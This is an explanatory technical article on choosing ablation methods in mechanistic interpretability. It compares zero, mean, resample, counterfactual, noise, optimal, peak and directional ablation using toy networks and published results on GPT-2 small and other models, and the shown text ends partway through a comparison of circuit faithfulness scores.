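# Choosing an ablation method: zero, mean, resample and other ablations, and the lessons of brain lesions

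## What is an ablation, and what is it meant to show?

An ablation is an experiment to find out what one part of a neural network does. A researcher replaces that part's activity while the network runs and measures how the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings. It resembles the older practice in neuroscience of silencing or destroying a piece of brain and observing which abilities are lost. An ablation doesn't change the network's weights, the numbers learned in training, so the damage ends with the run and the researcher can repeat the experiment on every part in turn.

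Such experiments usually end in a localization, the claim that a particular part or set of parts produces a behaviour. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list monitoring AI systems for dangerous cognition and modifying their internal mechanisms among the field's goals. Both depend on knowing which parts produce the behaviour in question. If the localization were wrong, the monitor or repair would be applied to the wrong part, and the dangerous behaviour would continue undetected and unchanged.

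### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this stream as a communication channel that all the layers use to exchange information, and that does no processing of its own.

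The stream starts out as an encoding of the token. Each layer then takes the stream as input, computes something and adds the result back in. Two kinds of component do this work. Attention heads move information between positions, so that a head at the end of a sentence can fetch a name from the beginning. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) work on each position separately; they transform what is already there and often supply stored facts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

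$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the encoded token, and $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are what the heads and the MLP of layer $k$ added. A part's activation is the set of numbers it outputs on a given input. A component is any part a researcher can intervene on, whether a single neuron, a head, a whole layer, a direction in the stream or a learned feature.

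Whatever a component adds stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it, so altering one head changes the input of every later component. The equation leaves out layer normalisation, as researchers often do for simplicity. Layer normalisation rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer reads it, and it makes some ablations considerably worse.

### Replacing an activation

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formally defines an intervention as replacing the mechanism that normally computes a variable with a constant, while leaving every other mechanism unchanged. A simple ablation does this to a component. The later components still run as usual, but on altered input.

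To ablate a component of a transformer, the experimenter has to choose a value to replace its output. A surgeon can remove tissue and leave nothing in its place, but *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output. Common replacements are zero, the component's average output over a sample of inputs, and its output on some other input.

Activation patching is related to ablation but more targeted. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with landmarks. The researcher runs the network on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component handles information about which landmark is in question. The shift doesn't show that the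 component handles the language of the sentence or the fact that the answer is a city, because the two prompts share those. Patching can run in either direction. Noising puts an activation from a corrupted prompt into a clean run to see what breaks the behaviour, and denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to see what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda mostly keep the word "ablation" for zeroes and averages, but many others use it for any replacement meant to disable a component, including one taken from another prompt.

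To turn the damage into a number, Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the ablation loss gap:

$$\Delta(M, A) = P(M^{\setminus A}) - P(M)$$

Let $M$ be the intact network, $M^{\setminus A}$ the network with component $A$ ablated, and $P$ performance on some task, measured as a loss (an average error). A large positive gap $P(M^{\setminus A}) - P(M)$ means heavy damage, and a gap near zero means the ablation made little difference. The ablated network is also scored against the intact network's predictions instead of the correct answers, so any departure from normal output counts as damage. The gap is meant to show how well the network could have done at the task without the component.

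### The indirect object task

The standard test case is indirect object identification. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose this task because a short algorithm solves it: list the names (Mary, John, Mary), discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

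They generated sentences of this form from 15 templates and scored the network by its logits, the raw scores it gives each candidate for the next word. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of cases.

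Wang and colleagues then traced the behaviour to 26 of the 144 heads. Some of these detect that a name has occurred before. Others, which they call S-inhibition heads, steer later heads away from the repeated name. Name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that is said to carry out a task.

To test the circuit, they ablated all the heads outside it and measured how much of the behaviour survived, which is called faithfulness. The logit difference changed by 0.46, or 13 percent, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the network's performance. They left the MLP layers running and replaced each outside head with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This average erases which names occurred but preserves whatever is constant across the sentences, such as the fact that a head is outputting some name.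 The test therefore showed that the circuit was nearly enough for the task when the MLP layers and these averages were also present.

Later work usually puts faithfulness on a fixed scale. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average score on the task, $C$ is the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole network. The definition still varies from study to study, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls it "often defined ad hoc". Every version depends on the replacement value chosen for the parts outside the circuit. A harsh replacement can make a good circuit look bad.

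### What a large gap is taken to prove

*Refit the Probe* (2026) describes how researchers usually interpret ablations of a single direction. They report a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the computation depends on the deleted direction, and a drop near zero as evidence that it does not. Ablating one component directly tests only whether it is necessary, meaning that the behaviour suffers without it. It is easy to mistake the result for evidence of stronger claims. One is that the component is sufficient, meaning that the behaviour survives, or comes back, when only that component is in working order. Another is that the component performs the computation, for example that a certain head detects the repeated "Mary".

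Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that a component can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. In the first, component C gives the right output only when both A and B are intact. Corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, so A is necessary, but restoring only A in a corrupted run doesn't bring the behaviour back, because B is still corrupted. In the second, C needs only one of the two. Corrupting A alone does no harm because B is still intact, so a researcher who ran only this test would conclude that A plays no part. But restoring A in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back, so A is sufficient.

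GPT-2 small contains something close to the second arrangement. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over the copying within the same run (an effect known as self-repair). A faithful circuit can therefore be incomplete. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) makes the general point that faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support, not how much the intact network depends on it. To look for omissions, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full network and compared the remaining performance. Removing randomly chosen heads revealed little difference, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 logits, 87 percent of the original score, so the circuit is clearly missing something.

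An intervention that restores or changes a behaviour can also mislead, because it may not work through the mechanism that the network normally uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) discusses a case in which patching a direction changed the network's answer through a route that was dormant before the intervention.

The claim that a part performs a computation needs different evidence, as Quirke (2026) shows in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, can add and subtract clock times. Setting five selected heads to zero lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, a factor of about 6.5 in probability, while the largest drop on other kinds of prompt was 0.486. Restoring the leading head's own activation at the prompt positions recovered 82 percent of the loss. Many papers would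 call it a time-arithmetic head on this evidence alone.

Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. If the activation carried the instruction to add, the answer should have shifted towards the sum. The sum's score rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the activation came from a control prompt that asked for the same computation as the target. The activation apparently carried some broad context of the prompt, not the operation of addition. This shows that a head can matter a good deal without performing the computation that its ablation seems to reveal. The test covered only attention heads and about half of the planned combinations of model and task, so some component could still carry such an instruction.

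### A head that always adds the same vector

A more basic problem affects even the claim that a part matters. Suppose that one head adds the same large vector to the residual stream whatever the sentence. Its activation carries no information about the input, so nobody could tell from it whether Mary or John gave the apple. But the later components were trained with that vector in the stream, and their weights are adjusted to it. Removing the vector can therefore disrupt them, just as a kitchen scale zeroed with a bowl on it misreads every weight once the bowl is gone.

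If a researcher sets the head to zero, the later components receive a stream that lacks the constant vector. Layer normalisation can make this worse. Suppose the constant vector has length 100 and the rest of the stream has length 10, at right angles to it. Normalisation divides the stream by its total length, which is about 100 with the constant vector and 10 without it, so removing the vector makes the rest of the stream reach the next layer about ten times larger. The network may well then fail at every task, including the indirect object task. If it does, the loss gap is large, and ranking heads by loss gap puts this one near the top.

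The ablation put the network in an off-distribution state, one unlike the internal states it reaches on natural inputs. The network was never trained to behave sensibly in such a state. Li and Janson therefore separate two sources of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried, and spoofing is the insertion of false or conflicting information. The constant head carried no information to delete, so its entire gap comes from spoofing. Replacing the head's activation with its average would lead to the opposite conclusion about the head, because the average is the constant vector itself and the gap would be zero.

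Wang and colleagues had this possibility in mind when they chose averages over zeroes. They wrote that zero is arbitrary, and that later components might rely on the average activation as an implicit bias term, a fixed offset in the calculation. Some studies still use zeroes, sometimes with a warning. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) ranks heads by zero ablation and acknowledges that this gives the later layers off-distribution inputs.

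Real networks contain large constants. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that up to four numbers in the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B are thousands of times larger than is typical and hardly vary with the text. Setting these four to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95 to 36.75 percent, while setting them to their averages left it at 68.94 percent. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. These are single entries in the stream, not the output of one head, but the same reasoning applies.

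The size of the effect is hard to predict. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a wider range of models and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. On one standard set of texts, zeroing the activations raised the perplexity of LLaMA-3.2-3B from 7.26 to more than 18,000, but that of Falcon-2-11B only from 4.91 to 5.28. Replacing the activations with their averages left both models' perplexity unchanged. The paper found no clear sign that distinguished the fragile models from the robust ones.

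Zero ablation correctly shows that the network depends on the constant head's vector, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the head has something to do with Mary and John. Putting the head's own activation back would not expose this mistake, because doing so restores the constant and repairs the damage completely.

For some components, the choice of replacement value makes little difference. *Through the Looking Glass* compared zero, average and resampled values for removing the components that a prediction depended on most, and the share of predictions that changed differed by no more than seven percentage points. Those components contributed a lot to the particular prediction, and all three values removed that contribution.

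## What does each kind of ablation remove, and what does it put in its place?

The common ablation methods differ in the value they put in place of a component's activation, so each answers a slightly different question.

Let $M_A(x, a)$ be the network's output on input $x$ when the experimenter sets component $A$ to the value $a$. The component outputs $A(x)$ in an undisturbed run. Let $D$ be the reference distribution, the set of inputs that supplies averages and samples, and let $X'$ be an input drawn at random from $D$, independently of $x$. The formulas below follow Li and Janson, except the one for noise, which comes from *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023).

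| Method | Replacement value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | How does the network do if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}[A(X')]$ | How does it do if the component always adds its average? |
| Resample | $A(X')$ | How does it do if the component responds to some other input? |
| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is a matched input | Does the component carry the information that differs between $x$ and $\pi(x)$? |
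| Gaussian noise | $A(x + \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ | How does it do if the component works from a blurred input? |
| Optimal | the constant $a^*$ that gives the lowest average loss | How well could it do with any fixed value here? |

Names for ablations vary between papers. Both *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) use "resample ablation" to mean replacing a value with one from a corrupted version of the same input, which the table calls counterfactual. Comparing two "resample" results therefore requires checking which inputs the replacement values came from.

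### Zero and mean ablation

Any activation splits into its average over the reference distribution and its deviation from that average:

$$A(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to explain why zero and mean ablation can disagree. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. The two methods gave opposite results for the head that always adds the same vector because its $\delta(x)$ is zero.

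Zero and mean ablation both match changes an engineer could make to a network. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so zeroing a head has the same effect as deleting it, as García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. Mean ablation has the same effect as replacing the head with a bias, a fixed vector added to the stream. García-Carrasco and colleagues used mean ablation to shrink GPT-2 small to the parts needed for a single task, removing up to 83 percent of its parameters. An engineer who wants to remove a head without replacing it needs to know the effect of zero ablation.

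A researcher may instead want to know what the head contributes to the indirect object task. Zero ablation mixes that contribution with the effect of losing $\mu$. *Thinking Sparks!* still used zero ablation, because the mean ablations it tried barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces them. This caution seems right to us as a general rule, because a sharper contrast between heads under zero ablation may come from their constants rather than from anything they compute about the input.

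Zero ablation is sometimes less disruptive than resampling. *Through the Looking Glass* also ran its experiment in reverse, keeping only the components that a prediction depended on and replacing everything else. The prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeroes and in 3 percent with resampled values. We can learn little about the kept components from the higher figure, because some of the discarded components normally lower the predicted word's score, and zeroing them removes that effect. The word can then score even higher than in the intact model.

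### How the reference distribution defines the task

Mean ablation removes the information that varies across the reference distribution and keeps what is constant across it. The choice of distribution therefore determines which information the experiment tests.

For the indirect object task, Wang and colleagues took their averages from sentences with three different names, although every sentence in the task repeats a name. Suppose that a head signals only that some name has been repeated. Its signal is the same for every task sentence, so an average over those sentences would contain the full signal, and mean ablation would leave the head's contribution untouched. Yet the network may well depend on that signal to find the right name. Averages over sentences without a repeated name lack the signal, so ablating the head does some damage.

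They also preserved grammatical information by computing a separate average for each sentence template. The fifth word may be a verb in one template and a name in another, so an average over all templates would mix the two.

Averaging over a broader distribution, such as ordinary web text, would remove more. It would probably remove even the information that the sentence is about people exchanging things, so a circuit tested this way would have to include the components that detect this. Both averages are valid, but using them tests the circuit on different tasks. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit's score reflects the researchers' choice of ablation as well as the circuit.

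Mean ablation can also leave in the information it is meant to remove. Li and Janson averaged activations separately at each position, across sentences of different lengths. If only one sentence reaches the last position, the average there is that sentence's own activation, so the ablation removes nothing. They avoided this by pooling all the positions beyond the length of the shortest sentence.

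### Averaging activations and averaging effects

Mean ablation averages the activations first and then runs the network once. Resample ablation runs the network many times, each time with the activation from a different input, and averages the effects. If $f(a)$ is the effect of replacement value $a$, the two methods compute

$$f\big(\mathbb{E}[A(X')]\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[f(A(X'))\big]$$

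These are equal when $f$ is linear, but in general they differ. For a head that outputs a name, mean ablation substitutes an average over many sentences, a blend of Mary, John, Anna and other names that may not act as any name at all. Resample ablation instead substitutes one particular name, usually a wrong one.

McGrath and colleagues prefer resampling because every replacement value is one that the component produces on some real input, while an average may not be. However, resampling adds noise. They ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model, using activations from 15 other prompts each time. On average this brought the layer's direct contribution to the predicted word close to zero, but the effect varied substantially from one prompt to the next.

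The result also depends on which effect is averaged. McGrath and colleagues average the change in a logit, so a rise on one draw can cancel a fall on another. Li and Janson average a loss, and every departure from the intact output adds to it. The same resampled runs can therefore show a small average change in the logit but a large average loss.

### Matched inputs and noise

Counterfactual ablation narrows the question further by pairing each input with a chosen alternative. For the indirect object task, Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to alter the names, and each picks out different information. In the original order, Mary, John, Mary, the answer is John, the second name. Changing the names to Mary, John, John makes the answer Mary, the first name, so both the identity and the position of the answer change. Changing them to John, Mary, John also makes the answer Mary, but keeps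 it in second position. A head that carried only the position of the answer would respond to the first alteration but not the second. Replacing the final Mary with Alice removes the repetition.

This precision depends on finding a well-matched second input, which isn't always possible. The activations at each position reflect the word there and its neighbours, so the two inputs need to line up word by word. Li and Janson pair "Paris is a city in the country of" with the same sentence with "not" inserted after "is". The extra word shifts everything after it by one place, so the ablation replaces the activation for "city" with the one for "a". They expect inputs to become harder to match as researchers move from artificial sentences to ordinary text.

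A counterfactual value also depends on the original input $x$, since $\pi(x)$ shares most of its words with $x$. Li and Janson call such a method a partial ablation because the replacement may still carry useful information about $x$. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total, meaning the replacement is statistically independent of $x$.

Gaussian noise is the least settled of the methods. In the version in the table, the researcher adds random numbers to the encoded words, runs the model, and uses the component's activation from that corrupted run as the replacement. Researchers developed the method for causal tracing, a technique for finding where a network stores facts, because it produces a corrupted input automatically. Heimersheim and Nanda report that it has since become less popular. The results depend heavily on the amount of noise, and with only slightly less than was originally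 used, the model can still recover the right answer.

Others add the noise directly to the component's own activation, which is again a partial ablation. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a Gaussian replacement is instead a total ablation. It discards the activation and draws each number in a new one separately, matching that number's average and spread over a set of sample prompts. This loses any pattern linking the numbers, so the result may be a combination that the component never produces.

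### Three toy cases

Ablation methods can give different results even in very simple networks. In the cases below, $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, the component to be ablated outputs $a$, and the damage is the average squared difference between the network's output with and without the ablation. The third case has a second component, which stays intact and outputs $b$.

| Component | Network's output | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
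|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 10 + s$ | $a$ | 101 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $a = s$ | $a^2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $a = b = s$ | $ab$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the first case the intact output is 9 or 11. Zero ablation makes it 0, so the squared error is 81 or 121, with an average of 101. Mean ablation makes it 10, which is always off by 1, so the squared error is 1. A resampled value is right half the time and off by 2 otherwise, for an average squared error of 2. Whenever the network passes $a$ on unchanged, the average squared error is the variance of $a$ under mean ablation, twice the variance under resample ablation, and the variance plus the square of the mean under zero ablation. The best guess without knowing $s$ is 10, so losing the component's information adds 1 to the error. Zero ablation overstates this loss about a hundredfold, and resample ablation doubles it.

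In the second case the intact output is always 1, whatever the sign of $s$. Running the component on a different input therefore doesn't change the output, and resample ablation correctly shows no damage. But the mean of $a$ is 0, a value the component never takes. Squaring it gives 0 instead of 1, so mean ablation shows damage even though no information was lost.

In the third case, $a$ and $b$ always agree, and the intact output is again always 1. A resampled $a$ disagrees with $b$ half the time, which makes the output $-1$, a value the intact network never produces. The average error under resampling is 2. Mean ablation sets the output to 0, for an error of 1.

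One can debate whether that last 1 overstates the component's importance. A network could output 1 every time without any information about $s$, and $b$ carries $s$ anyway. But this network gets 1 by multiplying two matching signs, so it needs both. Replacing $a$ with a constant $c$ gives an average error of $c^2 + 1$, so no constant brings the damage below 1.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish deletion, which loses information, from spoofing, which inserts false or conflicting information. This distinction accounts for these results. They describe two forms of spoofing. In the first, the replacement makes the network process the input as if it were a different one. In the second, the replacement contradicts what other components still carry, and the network processes the input in a way it never processed any input in training. The resampled $a$ in the third toy case is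 an example of the second form, because it can have the opposite sign to $b$.

The first form is easy to confuse with deletion. Suppose that a classifier has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. The intact network gives the right label a probability of 1. If it lost the component's information and responded sensibly, it would give each label a probability of one half. Li and Janson measure the damage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. Here it would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the activation from the other input, the network gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite. The inserted activation and the network's whole internal state are both natural, so staying on-distribution doesn't prevent this kind of spoofing.

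### Optimal ablation

Every total ablation deletes all of the component's information about the input, so if one does less damage than another, the difference must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore propose to use the replacement that does the least damage. For a constant $a$, define the average loss

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ compares the ablated network's output with the intact network's. Optimal ablation uses the constant $a^*$ that minimises $g$.

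A short proof shows that no total ablation can have a smaller gap. Let $R$ be the replacement value that some total method uses. It may be random, as in resample ablation, or always the same, as in zero and mean ablation. Because $R$ is independent of the input, knowing that $R = a$ reveals nothing about $X$, so the average loss in those runs is $g(a)$. The method's overall loss is the average of $g(R)$ over the possible values of $R$, and an average can't be lower than the smallest possible value:

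$$\mathbb{E}_R[g(R)] \;\geq\; \min_a g(a) = g(a^*)$$

Subtracting the intact network's loss from both sides gives $\Delta_{\text{opt}} \leq \Delta$. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, whose replacement value depends on the input and can therefore help the network reach the right answer.

Mean ablation is optimal in the special case where the later computation is linear in the component's activation and the loss is squared error. The first toy network meets both conditions. Real networks are far from linear, and in them the mean can be an arbitrarily poor constant. No formula gives $a^*$ in general, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it with gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks. The gap they measure may therefore be slightly above the true minimum.

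Even the smallest gap can include spoofing, as Li and Janson acknowledge. If a component normally carries strong and exact information, there may be no value that means "unknown". Consider a fourth toy network, again with $a = s$, that outputs $+1$ if $a$ is zero or more and $-1$ otherwise. Replacing $a$ with any constant makes the output the same every time, which is wrong by 2 on half the inputs, so the optimal gap is 2. A network that had only lost the information, and could output values in between, would output 0 and have an error of 1. Half of the optimal gap is therefore spoofing, which no choice of constant can remove.

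Although the constant carries no information about any particular input, it has been fitted to the task, so it might improve performance by a route that the intact network doesn't use. A small optimal gap is good evidence that the network can do the task without input-specific information from the component, but weaker evidence about how the network normally does the task.

### How large the difference is in GPT-2 small

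Li and Janson applied the methods to every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on the indirect object task.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual gap | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |
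| Average gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |

If all of the excess over the gap from optimal ablation is spoofing, then for the median component, spoofing made up about 89 percent of the gap from zero ablation, 67 percent from mean ablation and 82 percent from resample ablation. Most of the gap under each of these three methods would then be damage done by the replacement value.

The rank correlations measure how closely each method's ranking of components by importance matches that of counterfactual ablation. Optimal ablation agrees best and zero ablation worst. This is a useful check because the matched sentences were written specifically for the task, unlike the optimal constants. But agreement doesn't show that a ranking is correct, since counterfactual values can also spoof. The counterfactual and optimal gaps are close for the median component, but the counterfactual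 gap is more than eight times larger on average, so the two must differ greatly for some components.

The resample figure partly reflects how the sentences were written. The indirect object sentences come from several templates, so a randomly drawn partner may differ from the original in nearly every word. Li and Janson also studied a task about dates ("The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18"), in which all the sentences follow one template, and the loss under resampling was relatively low. We don't expect the percentages in the table to hold for other tasks or for larger models. Later studies have directly examined how often the methods pick out different components.

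### Peak ablation

Finding an optimal constant takes a round of training for every component. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) propose peak ablation, which takes less compute. They suppose that a neuron has a default activation when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that moving the neuron away from this default adds noise. To estimate the default, they sort the neuron's activations over a dataset into narrow bins and take the midpoint of the fullest bin.

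For most of the neurons examined, activations cluster symmetrically around zero, so the peak, the mean and zero are nearly the same. The choice between them matters for the minority of neurons with an off-centre peak or two peaks. A neuron with two peaks resembles the component in the second toy network, which takes only two values, with the mean between them. Peak ablation would set that component to one of those two values and show no damage. In the first and third toy networks, peak ablation would have an error of 2, which is worse than mean ablation.

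Pochinkov and colleagues tested the idea by replacing randomly chosen attention neurons in four models. With half of the neurons replaced, Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1 percent to 51.3 percent with peaks, 49.7 percent with means and 48.0 percent with zeroes. Resampling was much worse, at 18 to 27 percent, but they resampled from random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text, so the replacement values came from inputs quite unlike the ones being tested. In an image model, the three constants did about equally well. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, peaks did best with half of the neurons replaced but worst of the three constants with 90 percent replaced. Peak ablation has a small advantage in some models, but the study didn't compare it with optimal ablation.

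### Ablating a single direction

A component can also be a direction in the residual stream. The stream's numbers at one token position define a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in this space. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a direction for sentiment. The further a point lies along it, the more positive the text. To ablate a direction, the experimenter changes how far the point lies along it without moving the point in any perpendicular direction.

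If $h$ is the stream and $r$ is a vector of length 1 in the chosen direction, the projection $r \cdot h$ measures how far $h$ lies along $r$. The usual method, called directional ablation, subtracts that part:

$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\, r$$

When Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction, a model lost 76 percent of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. When they ablated it only at the commas, the model lost 36 percent. Commas express no sentiment, so the model had apparently stored a summary of the preceding words there.

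*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) ran a similar experiment with random directions as a control, and ablating these lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 percentage points. This control is weaker than it looks, because the study matched the random directions to the sentiment direction in length, which has no effect on the formula's result. How much ablation changes the stream depends on the size of the projection, which is usually small for a random direction.

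Directional ablation sets the projection on a direction to zero, so it is a zero ablation of one number, and all the earlier objections to zero apply. Suppose that the projection on the sentiment direction is about 45 for positive reviews, 35 for negative ones and 40 for neutral ones. Setting it to zero moves it far below its value for even the most negative review, perhaps to a value it never had in training, instead of making the review neutral.

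Researchers often find a direction for sentiment by taking the average activation on one set of inputs and subtracting the average on another. Any constant that the two sets share cancels, so the resulting vector shows which way sentiment increases but not where neutral lies.

The remedy is the same as for a head. The experimenter can set the projection to its value at a reference mean $m$:

$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\, r + (r \cdot m)\, r$$

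If $m$ is the average over neutral reviews, this moves every review in the example to 40. Each formula sets the projection to a constant, so both delete all the information it carried and differ only in the value they insert. *COSMIC* (2025), a study of how to find directions for refusal, calls the version with a baseline term affine concept editing. The other ablation methods can also be applied to a direction. Tigges and colleagues replaced the projection with its value on a matched review of opposite sentiment, which is a counterfactual ablation of the direction, and Li and Janson show how to fit an optimal constant.

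*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) shows why the reference point can matter in practice. It warns that removing the projection may not leave the model in a meaningful state. Directional ablation made one of the models it tested, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense.

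## How often do different ablations point to different parts of a network?

No one seems to have counted how often a published localization changes when the ablation method does. Most comparisons take the parts that one method picked out and score them again under another, and few repeat the search with the second method. The results range from close agreement to reversal, and some reported disagreements are weaker than they look.

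In an early comparison, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted prompts either with Gaussian noise or by replacing a key word with another word. They found that the choice could change which components appeared to matter. They preferred replacing words, partly because noise can push the network off-distribution.

Miller and colleagues extended the comparison to whole circuits. They list six choices an experimenter must make: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, what value to insert, which token positions to ablate, whether to destroy the behaviour or restore it, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. They reviewed seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices. They retested three published circuits, for the indirect object task, completing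 Python documentation, and recalling which sport an athlete plays. Small differences in method often changed the faithfulness score considerably.

### Single heads and small groups

The sharpest reversal comes from an informal experiment, published only as a forum post, on Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the residual stream as a combination of a few active directions out of about 16,000. One of these directions, or features, became active at the second occurrence of a repeated word, and the aim was to find the attention head that drives it. The test inputs were 2,000 sequences in which token B follows token A and A then appears again, so B is the natural continuation. Ablating the heads of layer 12 one at a time changed the feature's activation as follows.

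| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation makes head 3 look like the source of the feature. Mean-ablating any one head changed the feature by at most about 14 percent, and mean-ablating head 3 raised it slightly. A natural conclusion is that head 3 only supplies a constant, like the head that always adds the same vector.

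That conclusion may go too far. The averages came from the test sequences, which all contain a repetition. If head 3 signals repetition, its average could retain part of that signal, and mean ablation would understate what the head does. Averages from sequences without a repetition would help separate the two explanations. The experiment shows that a reversal can happen, but it covered only one model and one layer and didn't try resampling, so it can't show how common reversals are. In the same layer, ablating head 6 reduced a different feature, for parallel phrasing, by about 30 percent under both methods.

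Li and Janson found a weak correlation between zero and counterfactual ablation in GPT-2 small, which is broader evidence that the methods conflict even for single components.

*Thinking Sparks!* found little contrast between groups of heads with mean ablation, so it zeroed 5 to 10 heads at a time in two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the model with 1.5 billion parameters, the groups differed sharply. Zeroing heads that had become active through reasoning training lowered the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30.0 to 26.6 percent. Zeroing heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, lowered the scores on AIME 2024 and three other mathematics and science benchmarks to zero. In the model with 7 billion parameters, no group had such an effect, and zeroing any of them raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 percent to between 50.0 and 53.3 percent.

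We expect mathematics to depend less on the quiz heads than on the reasoning heads, so the sharpest contrast in the small model probably reflects general damage. The competition has only 30 problems, and ablating the reasoning heads lowered the score by one problem. The weak effects under mean ablation could even be the more accurate result if no group of ten heads contributes much that varies with the input.

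### Which circuit is best?

Changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of whole circuits. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored four circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had found one by hand, and automated searches produced the other three. ACDC removes connections between components one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output noticeably. EAP-IG estimates the importance of each connection from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. The mean and resampled values both came from sentences with three different names. The table gives each circuit's faithfulness on the scale where the full model scores 1.

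| Circuit | Size | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

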